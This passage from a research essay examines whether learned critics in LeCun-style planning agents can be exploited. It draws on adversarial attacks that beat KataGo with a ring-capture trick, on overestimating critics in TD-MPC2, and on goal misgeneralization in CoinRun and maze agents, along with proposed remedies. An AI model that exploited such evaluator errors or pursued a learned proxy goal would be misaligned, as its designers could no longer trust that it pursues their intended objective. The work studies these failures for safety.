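The planner picks plan B, which is worse. Plan B's cost counts only once because it comes in the first predicted state, so the sum includes no earlier state from which the critic could forecast it. If the critic predicted the whole remaining cost, plan A would total 9, since a cost at step 3 would count three times. The robot would accept a hard knock now to avoid a lighter one later, and more training could not help because the critic's forecasts are already correct.

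The charitable reading is that the critic applies only to the last predicted state. The totals are then 3 and 4, and the planner picks plan A. This fits the purpose LeCun gives the critic, and Sikchi and colleagues use theirs the same way. LeCun's sum also works if a plan has n steps and the critic predicts the cost exactly n steps later, because the sum then covers 2n steps and counts each cost once. His paper does not specify the delay.

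A theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 identifies extra terms that are safe to add at every step. Suppose a designer adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. By the theorem, adding the bonus does not change which policies are optimal. Any bonus that does not have this form changes which policies are optimal in some environments. Researchers call the method potential-based reward shaping.

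The bonus is harmless because its intermediate terms cancel. Without discounting, the bonuses over a three-step plan add up to Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and every plan starts from the same s₀. LeCun's planner could likewise add the change in the critic's forecast at each step, TC(sₜ) − TC(sₜ₋₁), instead of the forecast itself. This would rank the plans exactly as the charitable reading does.

The theorem holds no matter how inaccurate Φ is. If every plan ran to the end of the task, where the forecast is zero, a critic that affected the total only through these changes could never alter which plan was best. But LeCun wants a critic because plans stop early. The forecast for the last state then remains in the total, and an error in it can change which plan the planner chooses.

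### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good place to look for such errors. The rules give a program an exact world model, and the final score is an exact objective, so the only learned parts are the program's networks. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, uses one output of its network to propose moves and another, its critic, to estimate its chance of winning. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

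Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but could not access its parameters. The first attack caused KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too early. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely, and the researchers trained a second attack against the defended program.

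In the second attack, the opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that level, while the opponent loses to amateurs. For most of the game, KataGo's critic typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

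More search helped KataGo, but the opponent still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attack then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

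In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They also had the attacker and KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the win rates of new attacks.

| KataGo's defence | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
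| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |

The third defence changed the type of network. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, a Go program that used a transformer network and played at just short of superhuman strength was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

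The defences made attacks harder. The attack that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Against the program that had trained for nine rounds, another attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But the May 2024 network, the newest one Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost more than half its games to the strongest attack.

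These experiments are good evidence for part of Byrnes's case. A critic accurate enough to beat every human can still give a completely wrong evaluation with near certainty, and correcting it on known examples doesn't ensure that it learns the general principle. Amateurs easily learn how to defend a ring of stones, but what KataGo's network learns about one ring doesn't carry over to slightly different ones.

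These games are weaker evidence that a planner finds such errors by itself, because an opponent did the searching and led KataGo into the bad positions. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses. A household robot usually has no opponent, although LeCun notes that the world may contain other, potentially adversarial agents.

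### Critics that overestimate without an opponent

In tests on simulated robots, nobody is trying to make the agent fail. TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement-learning agent whose design resembles LeCun's. It has an encoder, a world model that predicts latent states, a policy that helps propose actions, and a critic that estimates the value of the last predicted state. Unlike LeCun's agent, it also learns to predict the reward.

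Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the critic's estimates with the discounted reward that TD-MPC2's policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high on a simple standing task in which each action consists of 4 numbers, and 231% too high for a trotting robot dog with 36 numbers per action. For a humanoid with 61, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task, where the critic predicted roughly 23 times the true reward or, in LeCun's terms, far too little cost.

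Lin and colleagues trace the errors to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the actions that the agent carries out and learns from, but the critic estimates what would follow if the policy chose the actions instead. The policy may favour actions that the planner never takes, so the critic isn't trained on them and its overestimates go uncorrected. Each round of training builds on the previous errors, and the planner amplifies them.

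Their small example has six states, two of which end the episode. When the agent starts from the left, the planner finds a reward of 10 and goes straight to it, so the agent never visits the other end state, which the critic overrates. When the agent later starts from the right, the same error leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that only followed its critic would have gone to the overrated state at once and learned that the critic's estimate was too high.

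This is a problem for LeCun's argument that experience corrects the critic. Until the agent starts somewhere new, good planning can keep it away from the states that would expose the critic's mistakes. The critic can therefore keep underestimating costs as well as overestimating them.

Lin and colleagues greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks by adding a training term that keeps the policy close to actions the planner has already taken. The change took fewer than ten lines of code. Across 14 humanoid tasks, the average reward at the end of training more than doubled, but the average improvement was slight on seven other tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. A version whose policy only imitated the planner did almost as well on two difficult tasks, which suggests that most of the improvement came from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

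The planner can also improve the critic. In an experiment with a simulated running dog, *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's critic on the actions of a much stronger agent. A critic trained without the planner greatly underestimated the reward and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. One trained with the planner underestimated it much less, because the planner's random samples had taken the agent to more states. Lin and colleagues found the opposite error when they tested the critic on TD-MPC2's own policy, so the direction of a critic's error depends on whose actions it evaluates.

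### A critic inside LeCun's own kind of world model

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, directly tests learned values in JEPA planning. Like DINO-WM, JEPA planners usually minimize the distance between the predicted state and the goal, but a state that looks close may be on the other side of a wall. Destrade and colleagues therefore trained the encoder so that the distance between two representations estimates the cost of getting from one state to the other. The fixed cost is 1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal, so the learned distance acts as a critic.

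They tested the method on two simple tasks. In the wall task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall, using either small or large movements, with 200 trials for each version. In the maze task, it had to cross a maze whose layout it had not seen in training, with 80 trials. The table compares the best version of the method with the best model whose encoder learned from prediction.

| Task | Learned value | Prediction only |
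|---|---|---|
| Wall, small movements | 71% | 55% |
| Wall, large movements | 96% | 89% |
| Maze | 63% | 54% |

In these tests, the learned value improved planning despite being wrong in places. Destrade and colleagues infer from the remaining failures that it is inaccurate, probably most for distant goals. Training contains few examples of any particular pair of distant states, and far from the goal the value changes so little between neighboring states that noise can hide the difference. A short plan also depends most on its critic when the goal is distant.

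They suggest, but did not test, a hierarchy of representations in which higher levels cover longer journeys. This resembles LeCun's proposal for planning at several levels.

### Remedies and their price

Several remedies keep the planner away from plans the critic can't score reliably. Sikchi and colleagues keep their planner's actions close to those of a trained policy. Without this restriction, their agent learned poorly on a simulated walking task. Lin and colleagues instead train the policy to act more like the planner, because they think restricting the planner would limit exploration.

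For agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, Sikchi and colleagues add pessimism. They train an ensemble of several world models and score each plan by its average predicted reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so disagreement among the models lowers a plan's score. On standard datasets from simulated walking robots, their full method improved on two existing algorithms by averages of 15.91% and 29.49%. These gains come from planning and pessimism together, so they don't show how much pessimism contributes.

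The same idea works with several critics. Suppose five critics all predict a cost of 10 for a familiar plan. For a strange plan, four predict 2 and one predicts 22. The strange plan's average is 6, so an ordinary planner picks it. A planner that adds the standard deviation, which is 8, to the average gets 14 for the strange plan and picks the familiar one.

But if all five critics learned in homes where floors dry quickly, they may all forecast almost no cost for mopping stone, and pessimism won't help. Go programs provide some evidence of shared blind spots. People have used the ring attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. But the computer opponent trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The programs have similar but not identical weaknesses, so an ensemble would probably catch some of these errors and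 miss others.

Another remedy leaves the critic out of the guardrail. In a safety version of their planner, Sikchi and colleagues set a limit on the predicted safety cost, which every plan must meet even under the world model in the ensemble that predicts the highest cost. The critic estimates only the reward that follows the plan. In a simulated car-driving task, this agent learned to drift round a circle with few violations of the limit. Planners without a critic failed to learn drifting because their planning horizon was too short. With this design, a high estimate of later reward can't offset a violation within the plan, but the limit doesn't cover harm that comes after the plan ends.

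All of this caution will also make the robot reject good plans that nobody has tried, which is the drawback Byrnes expected of simple penalties for unfamiliar plans. This may be acceptable for a robot that only clears tables.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

LeCun and Byrnes make different predictions about an agent that searches harder in unfamiliar surroundings. To test these predictions, researchers would need an agent with a correct fixed cost and a critic that judges only the last predicted state. They would place the agent in homes unlike those it trained in, with no opponent, and let it consider 10 plans at a time, then 100, then 10,000. For each plan the agent carried out, they would compare the critic's forecast with the intrinsic cost that followed, including costs that came long after the plan ended.

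If the true cost kept falling as the search widened, the critic's errors would be about as harmless as LeCun expects. If the critic's forecast fell while the true cost rose, the planner would be exploiting the critic, as Byrnes predicts. Researchers could then add pessimism and measure how many accidents it prevented and how many useful plans it blocked. They would also have to check whether the bad plans shared an aim. A planner that exploited unrelated errors from day to day would be unreliable, but it would not have acquired a wrong goal in Shah and colleagues' sense.

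## Goal misgeneralization in trained actor-critic and model-based agents

An agent has learned a wrong goal only if its mistakes lead toward the same outcome in different situations. Researchers have produced such failures several times in small video games, using a correct reward. Nearly all of their agents act through a trained policy and do not plan, so the findings about critics are the most useful for understanding LeCun's agent.

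### Coins, mazes and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level. They usually trained an agent on 100,000 levels with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method that trains both a policy, or actor, and a critic. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen.

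In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure became much rarer when only 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels (2%) had a randomly placed coin, and more such levels reduced it further. The small number of levels needed supports LeCun's view that experience can correct a learned module. But the researchers knew which feature to vary, whereas a designer who has never thought about how fast floors dry would not know to include slow-drying ones in training.

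The coin may have influenced the agents slightly even without those extra levels. Agents trained only with the coin at the right end missed it less often than the researchers calculated for a policy that couldn't see it.

Researchers trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These mice stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large, and by then going to the corner often missed the cheese.

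In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The training reward fitted "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" equally well, so whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted.

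The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The wrong goal, collecting keys, had started as a means to the right one, opening chests. Turner expects some learned values to form this way.

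Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. They use an agent's path to estimate whether it was heading efficiently for some goal or following simple fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tested the calculation on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the agent was goal-directed was 99.99% for a path that led straight to the goal's former location, and about 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

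### What the critic valued

The researchers tested what the CoinRun agent's critic had learned by showing it 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The critic gave a much higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference to the value at any stage. When the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the value, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

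They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The actor and the critic had thus learned different wrong goals, "move right" and "reach the wall", even though both used image features from a shared network. In LeCun's agent, the policy and the critic would also share an encoder, and these results suggest that sharing one does not make them learn the same goal.

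Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A proxy is something that coincides with the real goal, and it is non-robust if a change in the environment can separate the two. Reaching the wall coincided with getting the coin until the researchers moved the coin, and moving right coincided with reaching the wall until they made the wall passable.

In PPO, the critic only helps train the actor, although the phrase suggests that the actor is an imperfect copy of the critic. After each action, PPO calculates the error that temporal-difference learning uses to correct a critic, which is the reward plus the critic's discounted new estimate, minus its old one.

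PPO adds up these errors over the following steps, giving later ones less weight, and uses the total to make the action more or less likely. Suppose a step to the right earns no reward but raises the critic's estimate from 8 to 8.5. With the discount of 0.999 used in these experiments, the error is about 0.49, and training makes the step more likely.

Moving right was usually good throughout a training level. The level ended at the coin, so the actor had no experience of what lay beyond the wall. After training, the actor chooses every action without using the critic, so the critic's lower estimate beyond the wall could not turn the agent back.

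LeCun's planner, by contrast, uses the critic in every planning episode. Suppose the critic gives a value of 9 to standing at the wall and 6 to standing beyond it. A planner that compares these predicted states will stop at the wall, where the coin used to be. The disagreement between actor and critic would disappear, but the agent would still be in the wrong place.

The test with 950 images is therefore more worrying for LeCun's design than the passable wall. His critic trains on stored states and the costs that followed them. If the coin had always been beside the wall, those records would fit both explanations equally well. The passable wall matters more for his faster mode, in which a policy trained to copy the planner acts without it.

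### When training can produce a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn abilities that still work in new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions and simply fails.
2. There must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training but much less so, or not at all, in the new situations.

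According to the paper, almost every real task meets both conditions. The agent may still learn the right goal, and much depends on whether that goal or a proxy is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback, as keys did compared with chests.

In the wet stone floor example, the household robot's critic meets both conditions. A single camera image readily shows whether somebody is in the room, but not how long stone takes to dry, so the critic would probably learn the easier cue first.

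More variety in training does not help unless it separates the proxy from the goal. CoinRun's training levels varied in layout and obstacles, which made the agents good at running and jumping, but the coin was always at the right end.

### Which feature the agent learns

Some of the original preference for the yellow gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape, could have come from agents that could not see the line. After training more than 1,000 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reported in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. This made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

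They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and its training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had not learned "yellow" or "line" as people understand those words. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. The researchers suggest that agents that learned through the green channel went to the green line, and agents that learned through the red channel went to the yellow gem. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for about 56% of the variation in how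 strongly it preferred the gem to a red line.

In another test, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. A designer who tests one trained robot therefore cannot be sure that another trained by the same procedure has the same goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when training has more than one stage. They used PPO to train 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents were trained on one goal object, and others were given a second one in a later stage. They then ran each agent through a maze 100 times with each of 276 pairs of objects.

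The agents had learned fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never seen, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, the opposite of the original maze result. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network they used. They trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so some individual results may be due to the random seed, but similar patterns across many sequences make the general findings more reliable.

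Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. A feature that both goals shared gained value, while new features gained less. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and have the same learning rate, and the goal object's features gain value until the object is worth 4. The table shows an agent that trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses.

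| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the missing 2 and divides it equally between "black" and "cross", so black gains a value of only 1. It would have gained 2 if the agent had been trained only on black crosses. After the second stage in this example, a red cross is worth 5 and a black cross 4, so the agent still prefers the red cross, its former goal.

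In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model predicted the agents' choices well, but a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests.

LeCun's critic would also learn in stages if the robot moved from one group of homes to another. It could keep using cues from the first homes even after its forecasts became accurate in the second. But Brown and Young measured only the behaviour of policies, so it is still unknown whether critics keep old cues in the same way.

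### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If a few levels with a misplaced coin can correct an agent, designers need to know how many such levels are enough and how to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy goal can still do badly on the true goal in that level. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

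Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training may accept a policy that pursues only the proxy.

If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that fails completely on them and is perfect on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average, which is acceptable when ε is 0.01. But if all levels after training are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.5 on each by pursuing the proxy, its average loss also exceeds 0.5. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

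The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the highest reward any policy could earn in a level minus the reward the agent earns there. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. A mouse that always goes to the corner could have a regret of 1 in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary would keep presenting those mazes, even if they were rare at first.

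By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best possible under this objective has an average regret of at most ε in any mixture of the available levels. This follows because no mixture can produce more regret than the one the adversary would choose. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its level. The paper has a weaker version for agents that cannot, such as a robot that does not know how fast a floor dries.

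Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid games. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before the agent reliably learned the true goal.

| Game | Proxy | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that greatly improved CoinRun agents is therefore not a general rule. Regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version the researchers tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version edited difficult levels to create similar ones and knew the best possible reward in each. It worked well in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing, the lowest nonzero share they tried.

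In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible reward. When the same method had to estimate it from the highest score reached so far on a level during training, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in that game, so the method underestimated the agent's regret in the levels that mattered. If training began with no distinguishing levels, the method could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits could create some.

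Designers could use the same approach to choose simulated homes for training LeCun's critic. The adversary might generate a home with a slow-drying stone floor, an empty hall and a resident who returns an hour later. This would work only if the simulator could represent slow drying and the fixed cost included the resident's fall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, but they acknowledge that in practice designers may get it wrong there. Minimax regret could therefore reduce the critic's errors, which are Byrnes's second problem, but it could not solve his first, that nobody knows how to write the fixed cost.

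### Keeping several possible goals

Another approach accepts that the training data fit more than one goal and keeps the alternatives. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, Aligned AI's ACE, in *CoinRun*. They first trained a standard agent with the coin at the right end, as Langosco and colleagues had. In 50,000 new levels with random coin positions, it reached the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved or jumped right. The standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters rather than seeking the coin.

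The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with random coin positions, without reward, and saved images of its first 50 steps in each. By comparing these with images from training, the algorithm produced two guesses at the true reward, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximized the average of the two reached the coin 65.42% of the time. After a person picked the correct guess by looking at one image for each, further training on that guess raised the rate to 71.70%.

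These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own test of a proprietary algorithm. The agent also saw the new kind of level before the test, and it still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time. Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues, so their percentages cannot be compared with the earlier CoinRun results.

LeCun's agent might not need a person to choose, because its fixed cost would already register whether it had the coin. It could keep one critic that valued the wall and another that valued the coin, then simulate a level with the coin far from the wall. The fixed cost would show which critic was right. But a person or some method would first have to identify the coin and the wall as things to separate.

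### Agents that plan with a world model

A brief search of research papers found only indirect evidence, and no direct test, of goal misgeneralization in an agent with a learned world model. The search did not separately cover tests of JEPA planners or of replanning with a correct fixed cost, so such work may exist.

Even if Dreamer, the best-known family of agents with learned world models, failed in CoinRun, that would not settle the question, because Dreamer acts using its policy alone, as a PPO agent does. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Dreamer plans only "in the background", meaning that it trains a policy on sequences of events generated by its world model. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a variant, explains that the critic learns to predict future reward and the actor learns to maximize the critic's prediction.

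Dreamer also learns to predict the reward itself, as do TD-MPC2 and the game-playing agent MuZero, which, unlike Dreamer, plan while they act. If the coin is always beside the wall in training, a learned reward predictor may learn to predict a reward for touching the wall. A planner using this predictor could go to the wall even if its critic was perfect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the same danger in its example of a planner with a biased reward model. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost is meant to prevent this fault, so an experiment on these agents would not test his design.

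*Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), tests an agent with a world model in unfamiliar conditions. When the rules changed, an agent modelled on DreamerV3 fully succeeded in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 18.7% for a planner that knew the true rules. The learned model's error grew about fourfold over 16 predicted steps, and looking more than 10 steps ahead brought little benefit. This was a failure of ability, because the agent could not predict what its actions would do, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing another goal.

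Planners that set their own subgoals may also generate targets that they should not pursue or cannot reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate estimator trained to reject these targets, and argues that better estimates reduce both failures of ability and goal misgeneralization. The connection to goal misgeneralization is plausible, but the study was not designed to examine wrong goals and does not test it. The work is most relevant to LeCun's configurator, which also has to produce subgoals.

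### Whether a correct fixed cost would be enough

An example with CoinRun's numbers illustrates how a correct fixed cost could outweigh a wrong critic. Suppose an agent plans 10 steps ahead, a fixed formula gives a reward of 10 for the coin, and the critic has learned to assign a high value to the right end of the level. The coin lies 5 steps to the agent's left. With a discount of 0.999, fetching it is worth 10 × 0.999⁵, or about 9.95. Running 10 steps to the right earns no reward within the plan, but the critic assigns the last state a value of 9.5, which is about 9.41 after discounting. Fetching the coin is worth more, so the agent turns back for it.

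The margin is narrow because the critic predicts almost as much reward at the end of the level as the coin gives. If the critic's estimate rose above 10.05, the agent would skip the coin. No state in the game has a true value above 10, but TD-MPC2's critic overestimated reward by far more than that margin on some tasks.

If the coin is 30 steps away, no plan reaches it. The formula then adds nothing to the evaluation of any option, so the agent chooses based on the critic's estimates and runs right. Replanning at every step helps only if the agent happens to come within 10 steps of the coin. A correct fixed cost would therefore make the failure rarer without removing it, at least in this calculation.

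Researchers could test this by training an encoder, a world model and a critic on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end, while calculating the reward for the coin with a fixed formula. They would then move the coin, varying its distance from the agent and how many steps ahead the agent plans. They would mainly compare a planner that uses only the formula, one that uses only the critic, and one that uses both. Also testing a policy acting alone would show how much planning changes the result.

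Each planner should play once with the learned world model and once with the game's own program, which predicts every move exactly. If the agent with both the formula and the critic collected nearby coins but ignored distant ones in both cases, the critic would be the likely cause. If it missed nearby coins only when it used the learned model, the cause would be the encoder or the world model.

The researchers could then let the critic keep learning in the new levels and count how many distant coins the agent passed before it started turning back for them. LeCun's claim that experience corrects the critic depends on this number being small, since in a home each such mistake might cause an accident. The experiment need not take long. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut the training of one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, and the same comparison would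 work there with cheese in place of the coin.

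## What animal brains show about innate signals and learned values

Nobody has built LeCun's full agent, but animals combine innate signals with learned values. LeCun compares his fixed costs to instincts, and in Byrnes's two-subsystem theory, innate circuits train learned predictors. Researchers have studied how the two parts interact by changing an animal's needs, its food or its brain signals and checking whether its behaviour adjusts.

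### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. Each time the lever came out of the wall, a sound played and a tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing.

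The researchers then injected two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. None of them had tasted the strong salt water in this state, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now taste good. After five days with free access to salt, the rats were much less drawn to the lever.

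Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value the animal has learned, κ is its present bodily need, and γV(next) is the discounted value of later outcomes. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and bodily need leaves the learned value unchanged. In an invented example, a lever with a learned value of −2 and nothing of value after it has a pull of −2. If salt hunger raises κ to 50, log κ is about 3.9 and the pull rises to about 1.9.

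LeCun's intrinsic cost could work in much the same way, because it can take the agent's own condition into account. If it assigned salt a low enough cost whenever the agent was low on sodium, the agent could seek salt the first time it ran short, even though its critic had learned to expect something unpleasant from salt.

The experiment also shows that a fixed rule can give different results as the body's state changes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that certain dopamine neurons, which help to train learned values, became less active than usual when rats in their normal state tasted salt. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such effects with a drive that measures how far the body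 is from balance. In a simple version, the reward is the reduction in that distance. If a rat is 8 units short of sodium, a drink that supplies 3 units leaves it 5 units short, so the reward is 3. If the rat is already in balance, the same drink leaves it with 3 units too many, so the reward is −3.

The rats' behaviour is weaker evidence about planning, because they gnawed a metal lever that contained no salt. A planner would bite the lever only if its world model predicted that biting would help. Byrnes also says the rats might have generalized from experience, if they had sometimes been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food. He thinks an innate rule is more likely, but says the alternative is worth checking.

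### Thirsty rats that did not reach for a drink

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt study. Byrnes compares the two in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which he updated in January 2026. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then disconnected the lever and the chain and tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever, while the others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

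Byrnes thinks the delay is probably the main difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water came as soon as it retracted. The thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. He suggests that learned predictions of particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea, extend only a few seconds or steps ahead. A general forecast of how good a plan is extends much further, but it changes only with experience. The innate circuits can respond to a new need only if a prediction of the relevant event reaches them.

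One of Balleine's earlier results supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but did not go into the food dispenser. Their response to nearby food had adjusted to their being full, but the value they placed on the lever had not. The thirst result also depends on what the rats had drunk before. When the sugar water was more dilute, they preferred the lever immediately, perhaps because the drink tasted like the ordinary water they had always drunk when thirsty.

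LeCun's agent has a similar division between its fixed formula and its critic. If the agent's needs changed, the formula's output would reflect the change at once, but the critic could keep making forecasts that suited the old needs. The agent should have an advantage over the rats if its world model predicts the new condition correctly, because it can plan more than a few seconds ahead and train its critic on simulated states.

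A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague shows another difference. Rats lived in a cage with two doors, one to salt water and one to pure water. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and for the other half it opened the water door. The remaining door opened by itself from time to time. When the researchers made the rats crave salt and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which encouraged whatever action came to mind. A planner that compared the predicted results of its actions would press the lever only if it expected pressing to lead to salt.

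### Goal-directed actions and habits

Psychologists test whether an action depends on its goal by making the goal less valuable. For example, they train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, and then let the rat press the lever without receiving any food. A rat acting for the sake of the food presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* defines a goal-directed action as one that is sensitive to the goal's current value.

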